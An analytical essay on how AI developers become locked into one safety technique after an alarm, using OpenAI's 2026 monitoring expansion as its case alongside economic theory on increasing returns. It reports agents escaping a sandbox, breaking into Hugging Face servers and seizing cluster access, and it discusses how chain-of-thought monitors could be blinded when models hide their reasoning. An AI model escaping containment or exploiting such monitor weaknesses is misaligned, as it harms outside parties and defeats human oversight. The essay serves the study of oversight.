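# Lock-in to a Single AI Safety Technique or Evaluation Method Adopted in an Alarm

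## A case from 2026, and what lock-in means

Lock-in to a single AI safety technique occurs when an AI developer or regulator keeps using one method of testing, watching or restraining AI systems because of what it has already invested in that method, although a better one is available. Lock-in can begin in an alarm, a period after an incident or a frightening test result when an organisation is under pressure to act quickly and visibly. There are good reasons to pick one method then and apply it everywhere, since the next incident may be only weeks away. But AI models change within months, and a method that works on one model may fail on its successor, while the staff, computing infrastructure, rules and public promises built around it remain.

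"Safety technique" here covers evaluations, monitoring and mitigations. Evaluations test a system for danger. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a common form of evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria for judging the model's responses. Monitoring means watching what a system does while it works. Mitigations make harm less likely, for instance by cutting a system off from the internet.

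OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, went through an alarm in the second half of 2026 and had a much larger monitoring system by the end of it. The company has published a lot about that system, so the case is useful to study whether or not it turns out to be lock-in.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's response

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an internal evaluation. The models were working as agents, which means they could run code and use other software tools as well as write text. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no intended route to the internet. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that they included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails and a more capable, unreleased model. The models got out of the sandbox and broke into a database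 belonging to Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, citing OpenAI's later technical report, adds that the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and afterwards gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect customer data.

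OpenAI already had monitors at that point. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company had concentrated them on the two kinds of work it considered riskiest. One was the internal use of its frontier models, the most capable models that exist at a given time. The other was reinforcement learning on those models, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for good results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's claim that less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents went unmonitored. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour (deception, unauthorised action, cheating on tests) running on the July evaluations. So the first problem with monitoring in July was coverage, because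 OpenAI had not switched on its existing monitors where the agents escaped.

A second source of pressure arrived on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines that level in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards apply as its models grow more capable. Once a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, but does not prescribe a particular technique.

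In August, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then let jobs resume one by one under stronger isolation. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

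On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the system in more detail. It has four stages, numbered from 0, and each uses more resources than the last, so most activity goes through only the early ones. The third column of the table matters most for lock-in. Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and some of the stages read it.

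| Stage | What it examines | Does it read the chain of thought? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity, which small classifiers scan for signs of trouble | No |
| Layer 1: AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Yes |
| Layer 2: investigating agent | The agent's longer history and the purpose of the task; it can run code to check evidence | Yes |
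| Layer 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work only | The agent's records set against network logs, system data and earlier incidents | In part |

OpenAI has tuned Layer 0 to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. The company is still finding out whether the probes can detect kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before, so it also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. According to NDTV Profit, frontier reinforcement learning and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip Layer 0 and go straight to the AI reviewer. For these streams, the reviewer checks the record at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up room. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Where paging is on, the most urgent alerts usually reach a person within 15 minutes.

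Coverage had grown again by then. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that the system covered every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most work with any model that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. A version for outside customers covers some uses of the most capable models. It can pause a conversation, but it does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff.

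Between the August and October posts the system had a live test. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes after that. OpenAI then halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* recounts, and resumed on 1 October. (This was a separate stop from the two-week pause in August.)

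OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) placed monitoring within a wider scheme. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. By that date, the monitoring covered most settings inside and outside the company, including every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI concluded from the events of July that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It says that it uses several layers of protection to depend less on any single safeguard, and that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and system-level controls once the model has wider access.

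### What the expansion costs, and how well it works

OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than training it, so for every 100 units of computing used to run the watched models, the company uses about 20 more to watch them. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If half of the company's inference were monitored, the overhead would be about 10% of its total inference compute. The estimate also predates the October coverage, and OpenAI said that the overhead varied a great deal between kinds of work. It is still a serious commitment, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to the new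 monitoring systems and to alignment research, in an exchange quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

OpenAI ran its new monitors over the recorded behaviour of the July agents. In this replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, which was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI believes that its staff would have had time to step in. That seems plausible, since 30 hours is a long time for a team that answers pages in minutes. But the replay is the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI points out that no one has published an independent validation of it. The replay is also weak evidence in the way any test on a known case is, because the people who built the expanded system knew what the July agents had done, and the agents in the recording could not react to the new monitors.

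The September catch is better evidence in one respect, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. But it is a single case, and it happened in a training run. OpenAI was already monitoring frontier reinforcement learning before July, so the catch may be stronger evidence for the quality of the new monitors than for the decision to extend them to everything else. The main argument for that decision is still the July incident, which started in an unmonitored evaluation.

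METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, carried out a pilot review of the system as it stood before the expansion, covering the agents that OpenAI runs internally on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. They estimated that about 75 to 94% of these agents' traffic was eligible for monitoring, CNA reported. OpenAI has not published detection rates for the expanded system, so outsiders can roughly estimate its coverage but not the share of misbehaviour it catches.

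### How independent the stages are

The four stages provide fewer than four independent chances to catch a misbehaving model if they have a shared failure, meaning a condition that makes two or more techniques fail at once. In OpenAI's system, the obvious candidate is a chain of thought that stops being informative. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the intention out.

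If a model did learn to leave such things out, Layers 1 and 2 would each lose part of their evidence. Layer 3 has network logs and other records that the model's reasoning cannot influence, but it only examines cases that the earlier stages escalate, so it would never see a case that Layer 1 had cleared. Layer 0 is the only stage that does not need the written reasoning at all, and frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic bypass it. Bypassing it is a cautious choice, since Layer 0 is a filter and without it the AI reviewer sees everything. But it also means that on some of the most sensitive work, every case has to get past a stage that reads the chain of thought.

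This dependence is partial. Layer 1 also monitors the tool calls, and an agent has to issue commands to break into a server, whatever it writes beforehand. The sandbox and the network controls do not use the reasoning. The dependence is greatest when the actions look innocent and only the stated purpose reveals the misbehaviour.

To keep the chain of thought informative, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off the monitors, and keeps the sample in the training. If training lowers a model's reward whenever its chain of thought reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct and continue it, which OpenAI says it has observed. In terms of lock-in, OpenAI is trying to extend the technique's useful life, the time from when it is ready for use until it stops giving reliable information or protection. It is uncertain how long that will be, because Diario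 TI reports that OpenAI itself thinks advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals.

### What lock-in is, and what it is not

Under the definition at the start, an organisation is locked in when a better technique exists, the organisation can get it, and it stays with the old one because of its earlier investment. If any of these three conditions is missing, the situation is something else, though it can look the same from outside.

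If a company has used the same monitor for five years, but compares it with the alternatives every year and finds it better each time, its long-term commitment is sound. The length of the commitment is not evidence that it is sound or unsound. Some good techniques only work with a long commitment, because people have to learn to read the alerts and years of records make odd behaviour easier to spot.

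Standardisation also differs from lock-in. Organisations often settle on one method so that they can compare results. OpenAI tracks fixed sets of tests across generations of models to see where behaviour has improved or worsened, which it could not do if it rewrote every test each time. A standard shared between companies is more useful, but also harder to leave. OpenAI has said that all developers should monitor the behaviour of their most capable models. If they all did it in the same way, a firm that found a better way would have to persuade the others to switch or give up the comparison. A standard therefore makes lock-in easier, but it becomes lock-in only when a better method exists and people don't use it because they are attached to the standard.

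Obsolescence is a technique's loss of usefulness because the systems it was built for have changed. Evaluations give the clearest examples. A test can become obsolete through saturation, when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart or shows an upper limit on what they can do. Another cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. OpenAI writes that a test environment which looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial, and that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor. A developer who notices this and rebuilds the tests has experienced obsolescence without lock-in. Lock-in can also occur without obsolescence, when a technique works as well as ever but holds its owner back because something better has come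 along.

What ties an organisation to the old technique is the switching cost: everything that it must spend or give up to replace one technique with another. A rough formula helps here. Let $g$ be the monthly benefit of the new technique over the old one, $T$ the number of months for which the new one will keep working, and $C$ the switching cost. Looking only forward, the switch pays if

$$gT > C.$$

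If $g$ is positive but $gT$ is smaller than $C$, the organisation is better off staying. This still counts as lock-in, because the earlier investment made $C$ so high, but any mistake was made earlier, when someone let $C$ grow. If $gT$ is larger than $C$ and the organisation stays anyway, it is making a mistake now, perhaps because it is unwilling to write off the money or withdraw a promise.

Two features of AI complicate this calculation. First, models change fast, which shortens $T$ for both new and old techniques. A developer then has reason to switch more often, but each switch has less time to earn back its cost. A switching cost that would hardly matter in a slow-moving field can therefore be enough to keep a developer on its current technique. Second, $g$ includes harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose servers the agents broke into in July. A developer that counts only its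 own losses will underestimate $g$ and stay with a worse technique even when switching would be better for everyone taken together.

### Is OpenAI locked in?

A bulk commitment means deploying one technique across most or all relevant systems at once, before its limits are known. A staged commitment means deploying it first where the danger is greatest and extending it only after a planned review. OpenAI's expansion has some of both. Within weeks of the incident, the company made monitoring compulsory for a whole class of work while it was still investigating what its probes could detect, which fits a bulk commitment. But it drew the boundaries by capability and access to tools, tightened them for Astra because of a specific finding, and extended monitoring to external use later and more narrowly. The August announcement includes no planned review. It gives no date or measurement that would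 oblige OpenAI to reconsider the technique. A measurement or event named in advance for this purpose is called a review trigger.

The 20% overhead is the most visible sign of commitment, but probably a poor sign of lock-in. It ends when the monitoring ends, and if anything it gives OpenAI a reason to look for something with less overhead. The switching costs are less visible. In OpenAI's own comparison, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two sibling models, but OpenAI acknowledges that part of the lead came from instructions it had optimised for Sol. A new model would start at the same disadvantage, which a hasty evaluator could mistake for a real difference in quality.

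Infrastructure can increase or reduce lock-in. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes as a central service that must authorise every research job before a model can produce output for it. When a monitor flags a job to be stopped, it sends Control Room the job's identifier, and the output ends within 35 seconds. Control Room is hard to remove because every research job depends on it, and all requests fail if it goes down. But it appears to need little more from a monitor than a stop request and an identifier, which a quite different detector could presumably supply. If so, OpenAI has made its mechanism for stopping jobs permanent in a way that would make the monitors easier to replace.

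The company's record since July is also mixed evidence about lock-in. It gave up its reliance on sandboxing within weeks of seeing it fail, and a locked-in organisation does not usually move so fast. But it did this by adding other safeguards around the sandbox. Adding a technique during an alarm is fairly easy, because everyone wants more protection. Lock-in becomes apparent when a technique is due to be removed, and OpenAI's monitoring is too new to have reached that point.

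So the question is open. These are the facts that would settle it:

- Whether a better technique exists for the same work. This needs detection rates for OpenAI's monitors and for a rival on the same set of incidents, with the instructions tuned equally well for both.
- How much the monitors would still catch if the chain of thought told them nothing. OpenAI could measure this by hiding the reasoning from Layers 1 and 2 and running the recorded incidents again. A small drop would mean that the shared dependence matters little.
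- What the approved safety cases say. Every research job that involves agents now needs one, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. If the arguments name the present monitors, then replacing the monitors means reopening the arguments, possibly all of them. If they require a level of detection and leave the means open, a change costs far less.
- Whether OpenAI maintains a reserve technique, an alternative that it keeps tested and staffed so that it can take over if the main one fails. The activation probes are a candidate, but a filter that feeds a reviewer has not shown that it can do the reviewer's job. A reserve costs money while it sits idle, and what the organisation buys with that money is option value: the worth of being able to decide later, when it knows more.
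- What the company does when the evidence turns against the monitors. If their detection rate fell from one model to the next and OpenAI kept them in the same role, with a better technique at hand, its stated reasons would matter a great deal. "The alternative is unproven" can be a sound reason to wait. "We have told the public that we monitor everything" would be lock-in.

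## Why organisations under alarm settle on one technique

Two areas of research help explain why an organisation in an alarm ends up with one safety technique. Economists have studied increasing returns, where each adoption of a technique makes further adoption more attractive. Organisation theorists have studied decisions under threat, when people tend to fall back on what they already know how to do. Together, these findings suggest that people pick a technique because they are frightened and in a hurry, and keep it because everything around it has come to depend on it. The research deals with typewriters, railways, nuclear reactors and companies in trouble, so applying it to AI developers is an inference, and in places a fairly bold one.

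### Increasing returns

When one team at an AI developer installs a monitor, the next team can copy its software and instructions. Staff who have learned to read the alerts can move between teams. Results become comparable across models, and if a regulator then writes the method into a standard, anyone who uses another method has to justify it. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, points to a less obvious gain. He compares an organisation's internal communication channels and codes to long-lasting machinery. A developer's severity levels for alerts and its rules about whom to page are such codes. A new technique that produced a different sort of alert would make some of these codes useless.

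The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of increasing returns in 1989. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had worked it out six years earlier. Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose at once and keep the choice. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. But everyone also gains from choosing what others have chosen. Let $a_S$ and $b_S$ be the value of A and B to an S-type when nobody has adopted either, let $s$ be the value that each earlier adopter adds, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of adopters so far. An S-type gets $a_S + s n_A$ from A and $b_S + s n_B$ from B, and so chooses A when

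$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

Suppose that S-types initially value B 3 units more than A, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units to the value of the technology they chose. S-types are then indifferent when A leads by 3 / 0.5 = 6 adopters. When A leads by 7, it is worth half a unit more than B to S-types, so they choose A too. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing.

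Until one side reaches its threshold, the lead moves up and down at random, because each new adopter is equally likely to move it either way. If the R-types' preferences mirror those of the S-types, each technology wins half the time, and it takes 7 × 7 = 49 adoptions on average for one to win. Someone who knew every adopter's preferences, but not their order of arrival, could predict that one technology would take the whole market but not which one. Once one technology has won, a small subsidy for the other does nothing, because the gap in value keeps widening.

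Neither technology is better for everybody in this version. Arthur also built a model in which the market settles on the worse technology. In that model, all adopters have the same preferences, and the value of each technology depends on how many people have already adopted it. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the field, reproduces the figures for this model, some of which follow.

| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
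| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

Each newcomer compares A as it now stands with an undeveloped B, worth 4, and chooses A. After 90 adoptions, the next user gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if everyone had chosen B from the start. However, the early users would have had to put up with B while it was poor, and B's total value across all users would have caught up with A's only after 61 adoptions. If changes in AI models make both techniques obsolete before then, A was the right choice.

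These mathematical results hold only where returns increase. Arthur gives hydroelectric power as an opposite case. As suitable dam sites become scarce, each further dam costs more, and rival technologies end up sharing the market. Monitoring may be partly like that, because it uses computing power and the attention of the people who answer alerts, both of which are scarce. A developer whose reviewers are overloaded has a reason to try another technique for the next team.

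Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than any of his models. People adopt a technology for sound reasons, and by the time conditions change, the users and their supporting equipment have adapted to it. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the narrow gauge of British railways. This case seems to me the closest match to AI safety techniques, since AI models keep changing, and it requires no bad luck or bad judgement at the start.

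### Choosing when nobody knows which technique is better

In Arthur's model, adopters know what each technology is currently worth to them, but in an alarm usually nobody knows this. Cowan's *Tortoises and Hares* (1991) models a central authority that chooses repeatedly between technologies of unknown merit. Central control can raise the expected value of the whole process, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best.

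Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* describes the two effects behind this result. Each trial of a technology gives its users experience, which makes it more useful next time, and reduces the uncertainty about how good it is. A good technology that starts badly therefore gets fewer trials, improves less, and never produces the evidence that would show it is good.

Suppose monitor A catches 70% of incidents and monitor B catches 80%, but the developer doesn't know this and tries each of them once. If the two results are independent, there is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that A succeeds and B fails. If the developer then settles on A, it will collect evidence only about A. A more patient developer would keep testing B, but that is hard to defend to colleagues in the week after a break-in.

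A developer's central safety team can decide for everyone, so it resembles Cowan's authority more than Arthur's market. Arthur's model better describes choices made by separate companies, or by teams that are free to choose.

*Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan's 1990 history, covers a real case, the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant and dominates nuclear power today. As Puffert summarises the argument, engineers adapted the design from submarine power plants. Its backers rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War because demonstrating peaceful nuclear technology mattered more to them politically than searching for the most efficient design. Engineers then learned so much from building light-water reactors that it was rational to build more of them. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International also attributes the choice largely to factors outside the technology,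 and says that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate early on.

Cowan argued on scientific and engineering grounds that rival designs might have been superior if they had received as much development. They never did, so nobody can test that claim. The history is much better evidence that politics and timing determined the choice than that the choice was wrong. Of the economists' cases, this is also the closest to an AI alarm, because the decision-makers wanted something to show quickly, although they were responding to superpower rivalry rather than an accident.

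### Behaviour under threat

In Arthur's model, chance decides which technology gets the early lead. In an alarm the outcome is probably less random than that.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in similar ways. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, usually at the top. As a result they rely more on well-learned responses, which are probably right if the threat is familiar but may be badly wrong if the situation is new.

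The threat-rigidity thesis rests on a review of earlier work, including laboratory experiments on people under stress, studies of groups, and case studies of organisations in crisis. The evidence is firmest for individuals, and findings about a stressed person in a laboratory may well not apply to a company with thousands of staff. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979), which is well supported, suggests the opposite response. It holds that people often prefer a gamble to a certain loss, so a frightened company might try something radical.

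*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a related problem called the competency trap. An organisation gets decent results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and becomes better at it. It has little practice with the superior procedure, so it gets poor results whenever it tries it. This can happen without a threat, but a threat makes it worse by leaving no time to practise. The article is also a review, and it supports the mechanism better than it establishes the size of the effect. OpenAI's comparison of monitors may contain an example, because the company had tuned the instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the models it compared with Sol.

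An organisation in an alarm must also satisfy outsiders, who want to see it act. This favours techniques that it can announce and count. Coverage is easy to report ("we now monitor every training run"), while a detection rate takes longer to measure and may be embarrassing. The evidence for this effect comes mostly from histories such as Cowan's and from public responses such as airport screening after the attacks of September 2001, and motives in such cases are hard to establish. OpenAI has published more about its monitors' coverage than about their detection rate, which could be because it wanted to be seen acting or because it had the coverage figures first.

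### How the two could combine in an AI company

None of this research was about AI developers. The claim that an alarm compresses many adoption decisions into a few weeks, with the consequences below, is an inference from that research.

In the earlier example, adopters who prefer B switch to A once A leads by more than 6. If a developer's teams choose one by one, 49 adoptions might take years. But after an incident, management might order seven teams to install monitor A within two weeks, because A is already running somewhere and the staff know it. A would lead by 7 when the seventh team finished. Even if management withdrew the order a month later, a new team that preferred B would still choose A. Without the order, the chance that the first seven teams would all have preferred A is 1 in 128.

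The same arithmetic applies if B does not exist yet. Each adoption of A adds half a unit to the advantage a later technique needs, so after seven adoptions a later technique has to be more than 3.5 units better before anyone adopts it.

Rapid adoption also reduces what teams learn from one another. In an alarm, the tenth team to adopt a technique decides before the first has any results, whereas with slower adoption it could see how the first nine got on. To outsiders, the growing number of users looks like a track record, but it provides little more information than the original decision.

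OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 only partly fits the threat-rigidity thesis. It extended an existing technique within weeks and by central decision, as the thesis would predict. But it also paused training, which was costly and far from routine, and let two outside groups examine its monitoring, which an organisation that was closing itself off would be unlikely to do.

### Is harmful lock-in rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis think that economists have made too much of lock-in. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which is the dependence of an outcome on earlier choices as well as on present conditions. A developer that has chosen monitor A over monitor B could be in any of these positions:

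- First degree: the choice limits what the developer can do later, but A was as good as anything else, so nothing is lost.
- Second degree: B turns out to be better, but nobody could have known this when the developer chose. The developer may regret the choice, and changing it is costly, but given what people knew it was not a mistake.
- Third degree: there was a feasible way to recognise that B was better and to get it, at a cost smaller than the benefit, and the developer didn't take it. The opportunity may have been in the past, or it may still be open.

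Only the third degree is a remediable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it should be rare because people who can see a better outcome have a reason to bring it about. In the example where B starts at 4 and ends at 31, the owner of B could sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later. Users can also agree to switch together. If such an agreement would cost more than it gained, keeping the old technology is the efficient choice, even if it looks inferior.

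Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the field's most famous example of lock-in. Paul David had argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although August Dvorak's layout was much better. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the claim for Dvorak's layout rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert reports an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but he accepts that the cost of switching would outweigh the benefit, which makes QWERTY a poor example of harmful lock-in.

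David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that part of the sceptics' reasoning is circular. Because nobody has profited by moving to a much better outcome, they infer that none was available. This assumes that private profit leads people to the best outcome, which is the point in dispute. He also objected that the sceptics ask for proof that the losses from lock-in are large, and saw no reason why they should not have to show that the losses are small.

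I think David is right about the circularity, but pointing it out does not provide an example of harmful lock-in. Puffert offers a good candidate in British railways, which kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Scott, whom Puffert cites, estimated that modern wagons, with the necessary changes in infrastructure and ownership, would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. Collieries and other traders owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation. Most of the savings would have come only after the railways had replaced a large share of the fleet. Puffert is not certain that the case reaches the third degree, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules.

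I think Puffert's other reply matters more for AI. Foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, so many lock-ins will be of the second degree, and these can still do a lot of damage. For example, an attack that a monitor misses still harms its victim even if the developer chose that monitor reasonably.

The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on apply unevenly to safety techniques. Coordination is fairly easy inside one company, where management can order every team to switch, so their scepticism about lock-in is quite persuasive for a single developer. Coordination between companies is harder, and much of the benefit of a better monitor goes to outsiders who don't pay for it, so the inventor may not earn enough to subsidise early users. Their argument is weaker still for regulators. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and add that less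 is known about other settings.

A case can also move from one degree to another. A developer that adopts the best available monitor in an alarm and later learns of a better one starts in the second degree. It reaches the third if it keeps the old monitor once the gain from switching, $gT$, exceeds the switching cost, $C$.

### When an alarm breaks a lock-in

Alarms can also free an organisation from an old technique, as when OpenAI quickly stopped relying on sandboxing alone. Economic history has other examples. Farmers in one area tend to settle on the same method of pest control, because chemical spray drifts onto neighbouring fields and kills the predatory insects that the main alternative to spraying depends on. Cowan and Gunby, whose research Puffert describes, found that new pests and growing resistance to pesticides have sometimes disrupted these local lock-ins. Britain's small coal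 wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised the railways and collieries. David considers the long stability of keyboards and railway gauges unusual, and expects outside events to disrupt most such arrangements more often.

Nuclear power is the counter-example. According to *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, engineers kept the light-water reactor after severe accidents instead of moving to a new and safer design, because so much of the industry's knowledge and interests depended on it.

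These few cases suggest that a shock, such as an alarm, breaks a lock-in only if someone has a usable replacement or the shock itself makes switching easier. A familiar method visibly failed once pests became resistant, and farmers had another method they could use. Nationalisation put wagons and railways under common ownership, which removed much of the coordination problem. Reactor builders had no comparably developed alternative when the accidents came, so they had good reason to repair what they had.

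### Telling pressure from evidence

A team in the middle of an alarm can take about an hour to check how it reached its decision. The checks show whether the team chose under pressure, but not whether the choice was wrong, since people in a hurry are often right, especially about problems they have met before.

The easiest way to tell whether a team compared its options is to ask which technique came second. A team that did can name the runner-up and say what result would have led it to choose that one instead. If the only candidate was the technique it was already using, the team probably acted out of habit.

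It also helps to reread the written justification with a different technique's name substituted. Reasons such as "our competitors use it" and "we can have it everywhere by Friday" could support almost any technique. "It caught 18 of the 20 known incidents, and the alternative caught 11" is a better reason because it is specific to the technique chosen. Even then, if the staff spent months tuning the familiar technique and an afternoon on the alternative, the difference may mostly reflect how well they knew each one.

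The strength of the evidence for a technique depends on how many tests it has had, however many teams have adopted it. Seven adoptions based on one trial on one incident amount to one piece of evidence. It also matters whether anyone who reads the alerts every day took part in the decision. These people know what the technique fails to catch, but they can easily be missing from the meeting when control moves to the top in a crisis.

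If management set the announcement date before anyone had run the test, the test was unlikely to change the decision. Test results may also have little influence when progress reports keep giving the share of systems the technique covers and nobody asks how much misbehaviour it catches.

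## Estimating how long the technique will keep working

A technique that catches 18 of 20 known incidents this month may catch far fewer next summer, because the models will have changed. So a developer choosing a technique in an alarm needs to know roughly how many months of use it will get, as well as how good it is today. Even a crude estimate can reveal that a test will be out of date before anyone finishes building it. The estimate takes four steps:

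1. Write down the conditions under which the technique gives reliable information or protection.
2. For each condition, find out what is eroding it, and choose a measurement that would show the erosion.
3. Estimate how long each condition will hold. A technique that needs all of them lasts only until one fails.
4. Subtract the time it takes to set the technique up.

Schulz (2025) carries out the first step for chain-of-thought monitoring. He proposes that a developer relying on it should establish that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible. A developer can test each condition separately, and either can fail while the other holds.

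Listing every condition is worthwhile because modest risks add up. Suppose a technique depends on three conditions, and each new model has an independent 10% chance of breaking each one. The chance that all three still hold after three new models is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A developer that considered only one condition would estimate 73%.

### The ceiling of a capability test

The main thing to estimate for a capability test is how soon models will saturate it. This is unusually easy for METR's suite of software tasks, because METR expresses a model's ability in hours.

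METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. If a model's horizon is four hours, it has an even chance on a task that takes a human expert four hours. (The model itself usually needs much less time.)

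METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But The Decoder reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. With so few, one success or failure can shift the top of the curve a long way. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

A simple formula estimates the useful life of a capability test, which is the $T$ in the earlier rule on switching:

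$$T = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right) - S.$$

$D$ is the time models' ability takes to double, $H$ is the ceiling, $h$ is the models' current level, and $S$ is the set-up time. The logarithm is the number of doublings left before models reach the ceiling. If the ceiling is 16 hours and models are at 4 hours, two doublings are left. With five months of set-up, the test gives 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 months of use if ability doubles every four months, and 2 × 7 − 5 = 9 months if it doubles every seven.

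Both doubling times are realistic. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported the seven-month figure for the period since 2019 and said that the trend might have sped up since 2024. On the enlarged suite, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months, compared with 165 days on the old suite. That revision alone would cut the useful life in the example from almost six months to less than four.

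The table keeps the ceiling at 16 hours and the set-up time at five months, and varies the level at which models start.

| Models' level when set-up begins | Useful life if ability doubles every 4 months | Useful life if ability doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 11 months | 23 months |
| 2 hours | 7 months | 16 months |
| 4 hours | 3 months | 9 months |
| 8 hours | None: out of date a month before it is ready | 2 months |

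Adding harder tasks to double the ceiling to 32 hours adds only one doubling time. It also lengthens the set-up, because people have to do the new tasks first. To get three successful human attempts at each of 20 new 32-hour tasks, METR would need 1,920 hours of skilled work, about a year for one person, not counting failed attempts. More people could do this faster, but finding them also takes time.

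The formula also supports acting fast with whatever is available. Suppose that models are at 4 hours and that this figure doubles every four months. An existing test with a ceiling of 8 hours needs no set-up and works for four months. A better test with a ceiling of 32 hours takes five months to build and then works for seven. A developer that waits for the better test goes five months without a working test. If it immediately starts both using the existing test and building the better one, the gap is only one month. It would be a mistake to put everyone to work on the existing test just because it is the one producing results.

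### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that ability keeps doubling at a steady rate. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is decent evidence about the past, but the doubling time varies from four to seven months depending on the period measured. Progress also comes in jumps, so an estimated three months of useful life may include only one model release, and one unusually good model can end the technique's usefulness immediately.

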